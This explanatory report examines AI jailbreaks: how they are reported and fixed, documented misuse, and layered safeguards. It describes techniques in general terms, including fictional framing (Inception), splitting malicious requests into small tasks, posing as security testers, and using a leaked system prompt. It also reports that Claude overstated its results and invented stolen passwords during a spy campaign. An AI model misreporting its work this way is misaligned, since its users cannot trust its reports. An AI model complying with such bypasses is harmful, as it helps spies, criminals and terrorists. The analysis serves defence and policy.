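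Developers can check whether old weaknesses have returned by rerunning past attacks on new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company replaced its older jailbreak benchmark before GPT-5.4 came out. The new benchmark uses long conversations, derived from red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, did about as well on this kind of test, so the model itself was apparently no harder to jailbreak in this way. The test leaves out the classifiers, where OpenAI had added new defences, and the company describes the results as a rough guide that it expects to revise.

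### The jailbreak that Anthropic marked "resolved"

A jailbreak called Inception has an unusually long public history. It hides a dangerous request inside a fictional setting, where safeguards have difficulty recognising it. The main public record is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988.

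The centre notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its warning on 25 April, crediting Inception to the researcher Dave Kuszmar and a second jailbreak to Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight companies' services with almost the same wording. The centre considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought a weakness shared by so many systems made a serious attack more likely.

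According to the warning, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its company-by-company entries offer little support for this. Of the seven companies listed, only DeepSeek sent a statement, and the centre recorded the status of the other six as unknown. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek's entry lists it as "not affected" by Inception, although the warning also names it among the affected services.

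On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relayed a researcher's claim that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude. The researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models and reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried Inception again, and exactly the same prompts worked. He argues that even a basic blacklist would have stopped them, and complains that Anthropic doesn't answer emails from people who point out its mistakes.

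The Greek report links to an essay in IEEE Spectrum, a technology magazine. The news site AInauten gives its title as *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* and names Kuszmar as the researcher. According to iGuRu.gr, he described the jailbreaks in July. The CERT Coordination Center had already told Anthropic about Inception before that public description, in March 2025, about 20 months before the new test.

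The only evidence that Inception still works is Kuszmar's statement. If he is right, Anthropic may have blocked the prompts in 2025 and lost the fix when it trained a newer model. Or it may have closed the report without changing much, or considered the problem resolved because other safeguards blocked the worst answers. These explanations reflect very differently on the company. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know which versions of Claude resisted Inception and when.

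The consequences for tiered access are also uncertain. According to iGuRu.gr, the dangerous answers in Kuszmar's earlier work included recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. A jailbreak that produces such answers won't necessarily get past the separate classifiers that restrict hacking and biology skills to vetted users.

### Who accepts a report?

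Kuszmar had the help of an established organisation, but most people who find a jailbreak have to approach the developer themselves. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. These programmes cover traditional problems, such as theft of company data or access to other people's accounts.

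Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is probably right about the underlying weakness, which nobody knows how to remove quickly. But that is a poor reason to turn away reports, since a developer can block a particular technique much sooner if someone reports it.

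Google instead relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or they can fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe a method that works across many requests, and neither guarantees a response.

xAI told people to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. xAI may have acted on the report without replying, but FAR.AI later found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than the best-protected models.

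Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because the record could help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, but later retreated from that position. However, ignoring a report seems a weak legal defence, because the sender still has a copy.

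Researchers face legal risks because trying to draw harmful answers out of a model breaks the developer's usage rules. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks.

### Bounties in return for silence

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part in either, a researcher must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

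Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would give it to everyone. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published. That custom is riskier for jailbreaks, because attackers may be able to adapt the published technique to get around the fix. Developers therefore have a better case for keeping the exact prompts secret after a fix than software companies usually have for patched flaws.

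The current agreements restrict researchers more than this argument requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

Warning other developers is especially important because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, as Inception did. The current terms don't make clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic may also report it to Google. If they don't tell Google, Anthropic could block the technique while attackers continue to use it on Google's models.

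Strict agreements may also drive away skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

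Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. After Fable 5 was shut down, the company invited anyone to report cyber jailbreaks of the model without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Finders may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so the programme may appeal less to someone who has spent weeks on a difficult technique.

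Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this programme because of government pressure, and that the danger of the subject matter doesn't explain why the weapons programme stayed closed. The timing supports them. But defenders can repair a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes, whereas nobody can quickly repair the world's vulnerability to a virus. That difference could justify stricter rules on publishing a biological jailbreak, though hardly a ban on telling a government about it.

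### How long do fixes take?

Public information on repair times is very scarce. The cases above provide only rough intervals:

| Jailbreak | Reported | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of four private organisations on GPT-5.6 | Testing began on 3 June 2026 | OpenAI mitigated all of them before the launch on 9 July | At most 36 days |
| Amazon's technique for Fable 5 | Around 11 June 2026 | Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier on 1 July | About three weeks |
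| Inception, on several companies' models | From 6 March 2025 | By 25 April, various companies had reportedly changed their services | At most 50 days, but Kuszmar says it still works on Claude |
| LayerX's loophole in Claude | Weeks before 15 May 2026 | Still open on 15 May | Weeks, without a fix |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, sent to xAI | October 2025 | Only an automated reply by August 2026 | At least nine months, with no known fix |

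Developers confirmed the fix in only the first two cases, and both were unusual. OpenAI was fixing a model it had not yet released, and Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 until the government was satisfied. Neither case shows how long a developer normally takes to fix a jailbreak while the product stays online. The table probably also overrepresents extremes, because companies like to announce quick fixes and researchers complain publicly about reports that led to no fix.

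The harm from a slow fix depends on how soon attackers find a replacement. Suppose they need S days to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and R days then pass before the developer blocks it. In the long run, a working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

exposed share = R ÷ (S + R)

| Time to find the next jailbreak | Fix after 21 days | Fix after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 67% |
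| 15 weeks | 17% | 2% |

Very fast fixes nearly eliminate a model's exposure if a new jailbreak takes 15 weeks to find, but they still leave the model exposed most of the time if finding one takes only a day. Fixing jailbreaks quickly is therefore useful alongside safeguards that are hard to break, but is a poor substitute for them.

R also includes the time before the developer learns about the jailbreak. If an attacker uses a technique secretly for a year, it makes little difference whether the fix then takes two days or 21. The formula also assumes that attackers begin their next search only after a fix, but a group with several jailbreaks in reserve could switch to another one immediately.

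### Proposals for a clearinghouse

For now, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept jailbreak reports all year round, covering hacking as well as weapons. Some current bounties run for only a month or two and cover a single product or kind of attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to share data on jailbreaks and fixes routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders don't know how much the members use it.

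In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade the severity of each jailbreak, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, during which the clearinghouse could help them share training data for classifiers. Afterwards, it would pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers, help the finder publish, and replace the handful of anecdotes now available with statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them.

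In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to the CERT Coordination Center. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on AI developers' willingness to take part.

The CERT Coordination Center contacted seven companies about the Inception jailbreak in just over a month, which few independent researchers could do, and then warned the public. But it could not make the companies explain what they had changed. Outsiders can often compare ordinary software before and after a patch, but they can't inspect the safeguards on an AI developer's servers, so they have to keep trying the jailbreak to find out whether it still works.

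A clearinghouse could do this systematically by testing old jailbreaks on every new model. If one had done this for Inception, Kuszmar's claim would be easy to check. But the clearinghouse would have to store working jailbreaks, some still unfixed, for several companies' models. Anyone who stole the collection could immediately bypass the safeguards of many public models, so the clearinghouse would need much better security than a typical research group has.

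## Have attackers used jailbreaks to get help they were meant to be denied?

Spies, fraudsters and terrorists have used jailbreaks to get help that public AI models were meant to refuse. It is much less clear that this gave them abilities they could not have got elsewhere. None of the documented cases shows anyone using a jailbreak to get an ability that a developer had reserved for vetted users, although outsiders did get into one restricted model without a jailbreak.

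### A spying campaign run through Claude

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. At one technology company, the hackers had Claude search databases, extract data and sort it by value to intelligence services.

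The hackers got past Claude's training by claiming the work was legitimate security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it took one to four hours to find a flaw and build an attack, while a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve it. The activity was so persistent that it was eventually detected, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found over the next ten days.

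The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which cover the group's use of Claude but not of other AI models. Claude's output often overstated what it had found and sometimes included made-up results, such as stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check it.

### A hacking tool advertised on a criminal forum

In March 2026 a Russian speaker using the name Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a cybercrime forum. *Cato CTRL Insights* (Maor, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks, dates the post to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. On 21 June Trim introduced AI Pentest Checker, an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8, the open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning programs, and Trim said it would produce a report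 in under ten minutes.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Trim's own posts. Trim claimed that one of the jailbreaks worked 90% of the time, and another forum user vouched for the methods, but people building a reputation among criminals have a reason to exaggerate. Maor names no victims or paying customers. In June Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to make money from the tool.

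Trim also said the tool used a modified version of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Maor considers this a significant escalation, because an attacker who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them. But copying Fable 5's instructions into Opus 4.8 does not make it as skilled as Fable 5, and knowing the instructions does not switch off Fable 5's classifiers. Fable 5 had been offline for nine days when Trim announced the tool.

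Other criminals have jailbroken Google's Gemini. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who worked alone and ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, aimed at Americans. He used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts, set up computer infrastructure and help guess victims' passwords, as part of an operation that included cryptocurrency fraud. Google has also found criminal services, such as Xanthorox, that claim to have their own AI models but run on jailbroken commercial ones, so their customers may be using a jailbreak without knowing it.

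### Chatbots in Boko Haram's camps

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram, in 2025 and 2026 according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools the group had used.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists gave selected commanders training that included how to jailbreak chatbots. Both of the group's main factions set up special units to question the chatbots, pass the answers to commanders and manage accounts and subscriptions. When a chatbot refused, trained members tried to get around the refusal, asked their foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. They had six chatbots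 to choose from, so they needed only one with weak safeguards.

Former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful bombs, repair weapons and plan better-coordinated attacks with fewer fighters. But AI did not always help. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

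Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may have credited AI with improvements that had other causes. Some of their requests were for general or dual-use information, which a chatbot might have provided without a jailbreak. The study did not test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards.

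### What attackers did after a refusal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes several cases in which the safeguards worked only in part:

| User | What the safeguards stopped | What the user still got |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of a spying program, by dividing the project into smaller tasks |
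| User linked to Chinese police | A first request for a report on suppressing dissent | On a further attempt, a report naming ten private citizens to target |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Many requests | Guidance software for a rocket that apparently failed its field test |
| Bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve | Dangerous work on the stronger models | Help with planning and data analysis from two of the weakest models |

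The bird flu case is encouraging. The researcher was planning experiments that could have helped the virus spread among mammals, but the biology classifiers limited the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have.

In another case, a service for virologists automatically switched to a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's safeguards worked, but the researchers could still get an answer, so how much the safeguards protected the public depended on how capable the other model was.

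Misuse does not always involve a jailbreak, so counting every case as one would exaggerate how often jailbreaks succeed. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Several hackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A stolen key hides who is using the model and makes someone else pay, but it doesn't by itself get past the model's refusals.

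### Did the help go beyond what other tools offered?

In most cases attackers seem to have gained speed and labour more than new abilities. The Chinese spying campaign relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, which Claude operated. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found that hackers mostly added AI to their existing methods. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique.

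Help that only saves an attacker labour can still lead to a lot of harm. One French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party donors and members. Anthropic believes campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. Someone who could do every step by hand may still never attack 42 organisations without help.

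The strongest evidence of a deeper gain comes from a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates. They had Claude search for flaws around the clock, and it found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. A separate search of network devices turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. This is closer to the expert work developers now try to reserve for vetted users. But Anthropic does not mention a jailbreak in its account or compare Claude with other models on the same task.

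To find out whether a jailbreak provided a real capability gain, investigators would have to give the attacker's task to the best open-weight model and see how much worse the result was. None of the published cases includes this test.

Trim posted advice to switch to Kimi, GLM-5 or MiniMax when Claude refused a request, or to rent a server for $3 an hour and run GLM-5 with its restrictions removed. A black-market key for Claude cost $4, so attackers with simple needs could have managed without a jailbreak for about the same price. But Trim used Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate the most serious flaws and GLM-5 to write reports, which suggests that Trim thought Claude was better at the harder task.

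The gains that former Boko Haram members described also look gradual. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. A jailbreak that gave such a group expert help with biology would be far more dangerous than anything documented so far.

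### Has a jailbreak opened a restricted tier?

The spying campaign and the training of Boko Haram's commanders took place before OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their current access tiers in 2026, so neither is an example of a jailbreak defeating those tiers. The spies did get help that even vetted users are now denied, but from a model much weaker at hacking than today's restricted models.

The most direct evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking done with its Fable or Mythos models. The hackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model in the report was illicit distillation, apparently by the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, explicitly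 because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox searched Telegram for people offering jailbreaks. It found someone who claimed to have them for Opus 4.8 and nearly every other major model, but it found no offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The lack of offers is weak evidence that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak, because the model was on sale for only three days that month.

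In April, outsiders gained access to a restricted model without a jailbreak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly kept using it, but not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Mythos Preview had no public version that they could have jailbroken instead.

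A Russian-speaking criminal group later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes and stole several customers' keys, but never reached the model. Anthropic has seen other groups look for restricted models through suppliers, outside testers and trusted access programmes. Better safeguards on the public version would not stop these attacks, because they target the people and companies that already have access.

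There is even less evidence about OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came out on 25 February, too early to show whether anyone had got around the programme.

### The cases that nobody finds

Developers are most likely to catch attackers who use their models heavily. If each harmful request had an independent 1% chance of leading to an investigation, a group that made 1,000 requests would almost certainly be caught, but someone who made five would have only about a 5% chance of being caught. The public record would then contain many long hacking campaigns and very few short exchanges about weapons, even if both were common. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 cannot include accounts that Anthropic missed.

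Some users make detection harder. The service for virologists sent its requests under an arrangement in which the provider does not store their content. Others use several models, so no single developer sees the whole operation. Developers also cannot monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse.

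In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Better detection may explain some of the apparent growth in misuse, but misuse could also be growing faster than the published cases suggest.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's finding that nobody used Fable 5 for malicious hacking. Suppose five groups had done so. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that there were fewer. If the chance was 5%, it would miss all five about 77% of the time. Anthropic has not published its detection rate, but it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which should make misuse easier to find than on services that keep no records.

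## What protection remains once the safeguards are bypassed?

Someone who jailbreaks the public version gets a forbidden answer, but the developer usually still has a record of the conversation and control of the account. The developer can find the misuse later, ban the user and fix the weakness. These measures are most useful against long projects. They do little to stop someone who needs a single answer, and nothing to stop someone who switches to a similar model that nobody monitors.

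### Finding misuse after the fact

A real-time monitor has only seconds to assess a request, but a later review can cover everything an account has done. One request to combine several flaws into an attack might come from a curious student, while repeated requests are more likely to be part of a sustained effort. OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts that use GPT-5.6. An account that reaches a threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one.

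Review prevents harm only if it is faster than the attacker. Anthropic describes criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. In another attack, they used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A review the next day would have been too late for those victims, though it might have protected later ones. Building a biological weapon would probably take much longer, which would give an AI developer more time to alert the authorities.

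Records may also deter attackers. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers could open fake accounts and talk a model into helping, but that the developer's logs would expose their methods, goals and targets if they were discovered later. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of the best models. The argument is plausible, but Saxe doesn't measure the effect, and the Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 were evidently willing to take the risk.

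Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so its staff can search it for earlier uses of a jailbreak. If someone reports a new jailbreak on 31 July, staff can look for other people who used it that month, but they may find no trace of anyone who used it in May. If an attacker spreads a project evenly over three months, the records cover at most about a third of it at any time, unless an early warning leads staff to save more.

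Anthropic says that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", some of whom presumably handle confidential material and would prefer that the company store nothing. The stored conversations could also be stolen.

### Bans, logins and borders

Instead of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the model's most advanced biology and hacking help. These options are useful because the account may belong to a defender. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" for dual-use subjects.

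Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI may see thousands of users behind one customer account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic so that it can restrict one user without cutting off the rest. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole app and leaving the attacker's access in place.

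Banning an account doesn't stop the person behind it from using another. Boko Haram's members switched accounts when a chatbot refused them, and other attackers use accounts that belong to someone else. Suspected ShinyHunters criminals stole AI keys from their targets' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform. Identity checks do little against this kind of theft, because the key belongs to a genuine customer.

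OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for vetted users, whose accounts are worth more to a thief. A hardware key, for example, works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. But after a login, the website gives the browser a token that keeps the user signed in, and a thief who copies the token can skip the login. One ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Strong logins also can't stop an insider from sharing access, which is reportedly how outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

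Developers also limit access by region. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict high-risk organisations and users in high-risk jurisdictions, but gives no details. Such limits can stop a company that signs up under its own name, but they are weaker against someone who hides their location or buys access through an intermediary. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic caught was working in a country it doesn't serve, so the regional limit had failed before the classifiers helped. Regional limits also exclude honest scientists and defenders because of where they live.

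### Is it enough for a jailbreak to be slow, costly and detectable?

Developers call this combination defence in depth, meaning that an attacker who gets past one layer of protection still faces the others. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to ensure that every jailbreak would either be narrow or require a lot of resources to find, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. The company claims only that the model's risks are comparable to those of models already on sale across the industry, not that the model is harmless.

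The argument works best against an attacker who needs a lot of time and can't afford to lose an account. Suppose a hacking project takes 200 turns, and each turn has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who can continue the project from a new account should expect about ten bans. Their cost depends on what the attacker has to replace each time:

| What the attacker has to replace after each ban | Cost per ban | Cost of ten bans |
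|---|---|---|
| A stolen key | $4 | $40 |
| An account opened with a false identity | $500 | $5,000 |
| A stolen key and a jailbreak | $10,004 | $100,040 |

The $4 figure is the price of a black-market Claude key in one case, and the other prices are assumptions. Bans alone would barely slow an attacker with a supply of stolen keys. Monitoring hinders the attacker far more if it shows the developer how the jailbreak works, because the developer can then block the technique on every account. But the developer has to do this quickly. If the fix takes three weeks and the attacker finishes in two, the attacker never needs a second jailbreak and spends only $40 replacing the ten banned keys.

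In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6, experts got past the real-time safeguards and completed long hacking tasks. The tests did not measure how soon OpenAI would have noticed and banned an ordinary customer doing the same. A proper test of defence in depth would give skilled red-teamers ordinary accounts, leave all enforcement switched on, and record how much of a harmful project they finished.

An attacker who needs only one answer is harder to stop. OpenAI worries less about this in biology because it hypothesizes that an attacker there would need repeated help. That hypothesis is more convincing for beginners than for experts, who are also part of OpenAI's threat model and might lack only one piece of knowledge.

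Bans can still help before such an attacker succeeds. OpenAI wrote new test tasks based on especially serious biological threats, and in early results its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give an attacker nearly an even chance of at least one answer. But nine or ten of those attempts would usually be blocked, which might be enough for OpenAI to ban the account. Once the attacker has an answer, the remaining obstacles are outside the model, such as getting materials and doing the laboratory work.

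### Designs that rely less on safeguards

A developer could check the identity of everyone who uses the public version. A banned user would then find it harder to return, and the developer could link several accounts to one person. Checks that covered nationality might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 online for Americans in June instead of switching it off for everyone.

Identity checks would greatly reduce users' privacy, because the developer or its contractor would have to verify hundreds of millions of people. Large collections of identity data attract thieves. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from one technology provider, and that Russian spies took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. People might also stop asking about an illness or criticising their government if the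 developer knew their names. If the checks wrongly rejected 1% of 200 million honest users, two million people would lose access, while criminals could keep using stolen accounts.

Keeping the most capable model from the public protects privacy better and leaves fewer capabilities for a jailbreaker to unlock. But everyone outside the restricted tier loses access to the stronger model for harmless uses. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, according to Peter Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A developer that responds by admitting more organisations gives thieves more accounts to target.

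Removing dangerous knowledge during training would offer more protection, because even a perfect jailbreak would unlock little. It needs no identity checks or stored conversations. It could also give open-weight models some protection, as long as nobody trains the knowledge back in. The drawback is that vaccine researchers would lose access to the same knowledge as terrorists. To serve vetted biologists, the developer would have to train a second model or supply the missing material separately. Developers still mostly can't remove hacking skills this way, because those skills overlap with programming.

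A staged release is meant to give defenders a head start, on the assumption that dangerous abilities will spread. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Even Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models known in China as Zhipu, has tried this approach. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. It released the weights some weeks later.

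Staged release takes away little privacy, and the public loses access only for a while. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and every affected organisation has to install it. The time available for this is also shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

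### The weakest model an attacker can use

If a rival model has similar abilities and poor safeguards, an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a well-guarded one. A restricted tier therefore protects only the abilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. FAR.AI found hosted models that cost very little to jailbreak. Developers can improve the safeguards on hosted models, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

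GLM-5.3 shows how quickly such a model can reduce the value of a restriction. The table compares it with Anthropic's restricted models. The figures are Anthropic's test results, which Vonk (2026) relays in *Open weights, no brakes*, and Z.ai's, which Baptista and Chen reported.

| Task | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
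| Taking full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance, so an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April. The open-weight model also matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was far behind at turning them into attacks. Restricting Mythos 5 still kept that valuable skill from attackers, but it withheld less than it had in June.

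In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's restrictions would cost about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues had an interest in the result because they published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and accuses it of copying Claude's answers. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

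Other open-weight developers are moving just as fast. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. This suggests that a developer can add a lot of hacking skill to an existing model without the expense of training a new one.

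An attacker might even prefer a slightly worse open-weight model. Saxe points out that someone can run GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, where no developer keeps logs or closes accounts. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at about $46 for a long simulated attack on a company network, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

How much harm this does is still unclear. Over a month after Z.ai released the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence of change, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert (2026) was less comfortable with "fine" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but still expected expensive disruption more than disaster. In one example from the research group Epoch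 AI, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit it.

The lack of visible attacks in the first month is weak evidence either way. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. The surge in disclosures in October is just as ambiguous, because defenders using AI to find flaws would also produce one.

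### A minimum standard for safeguards

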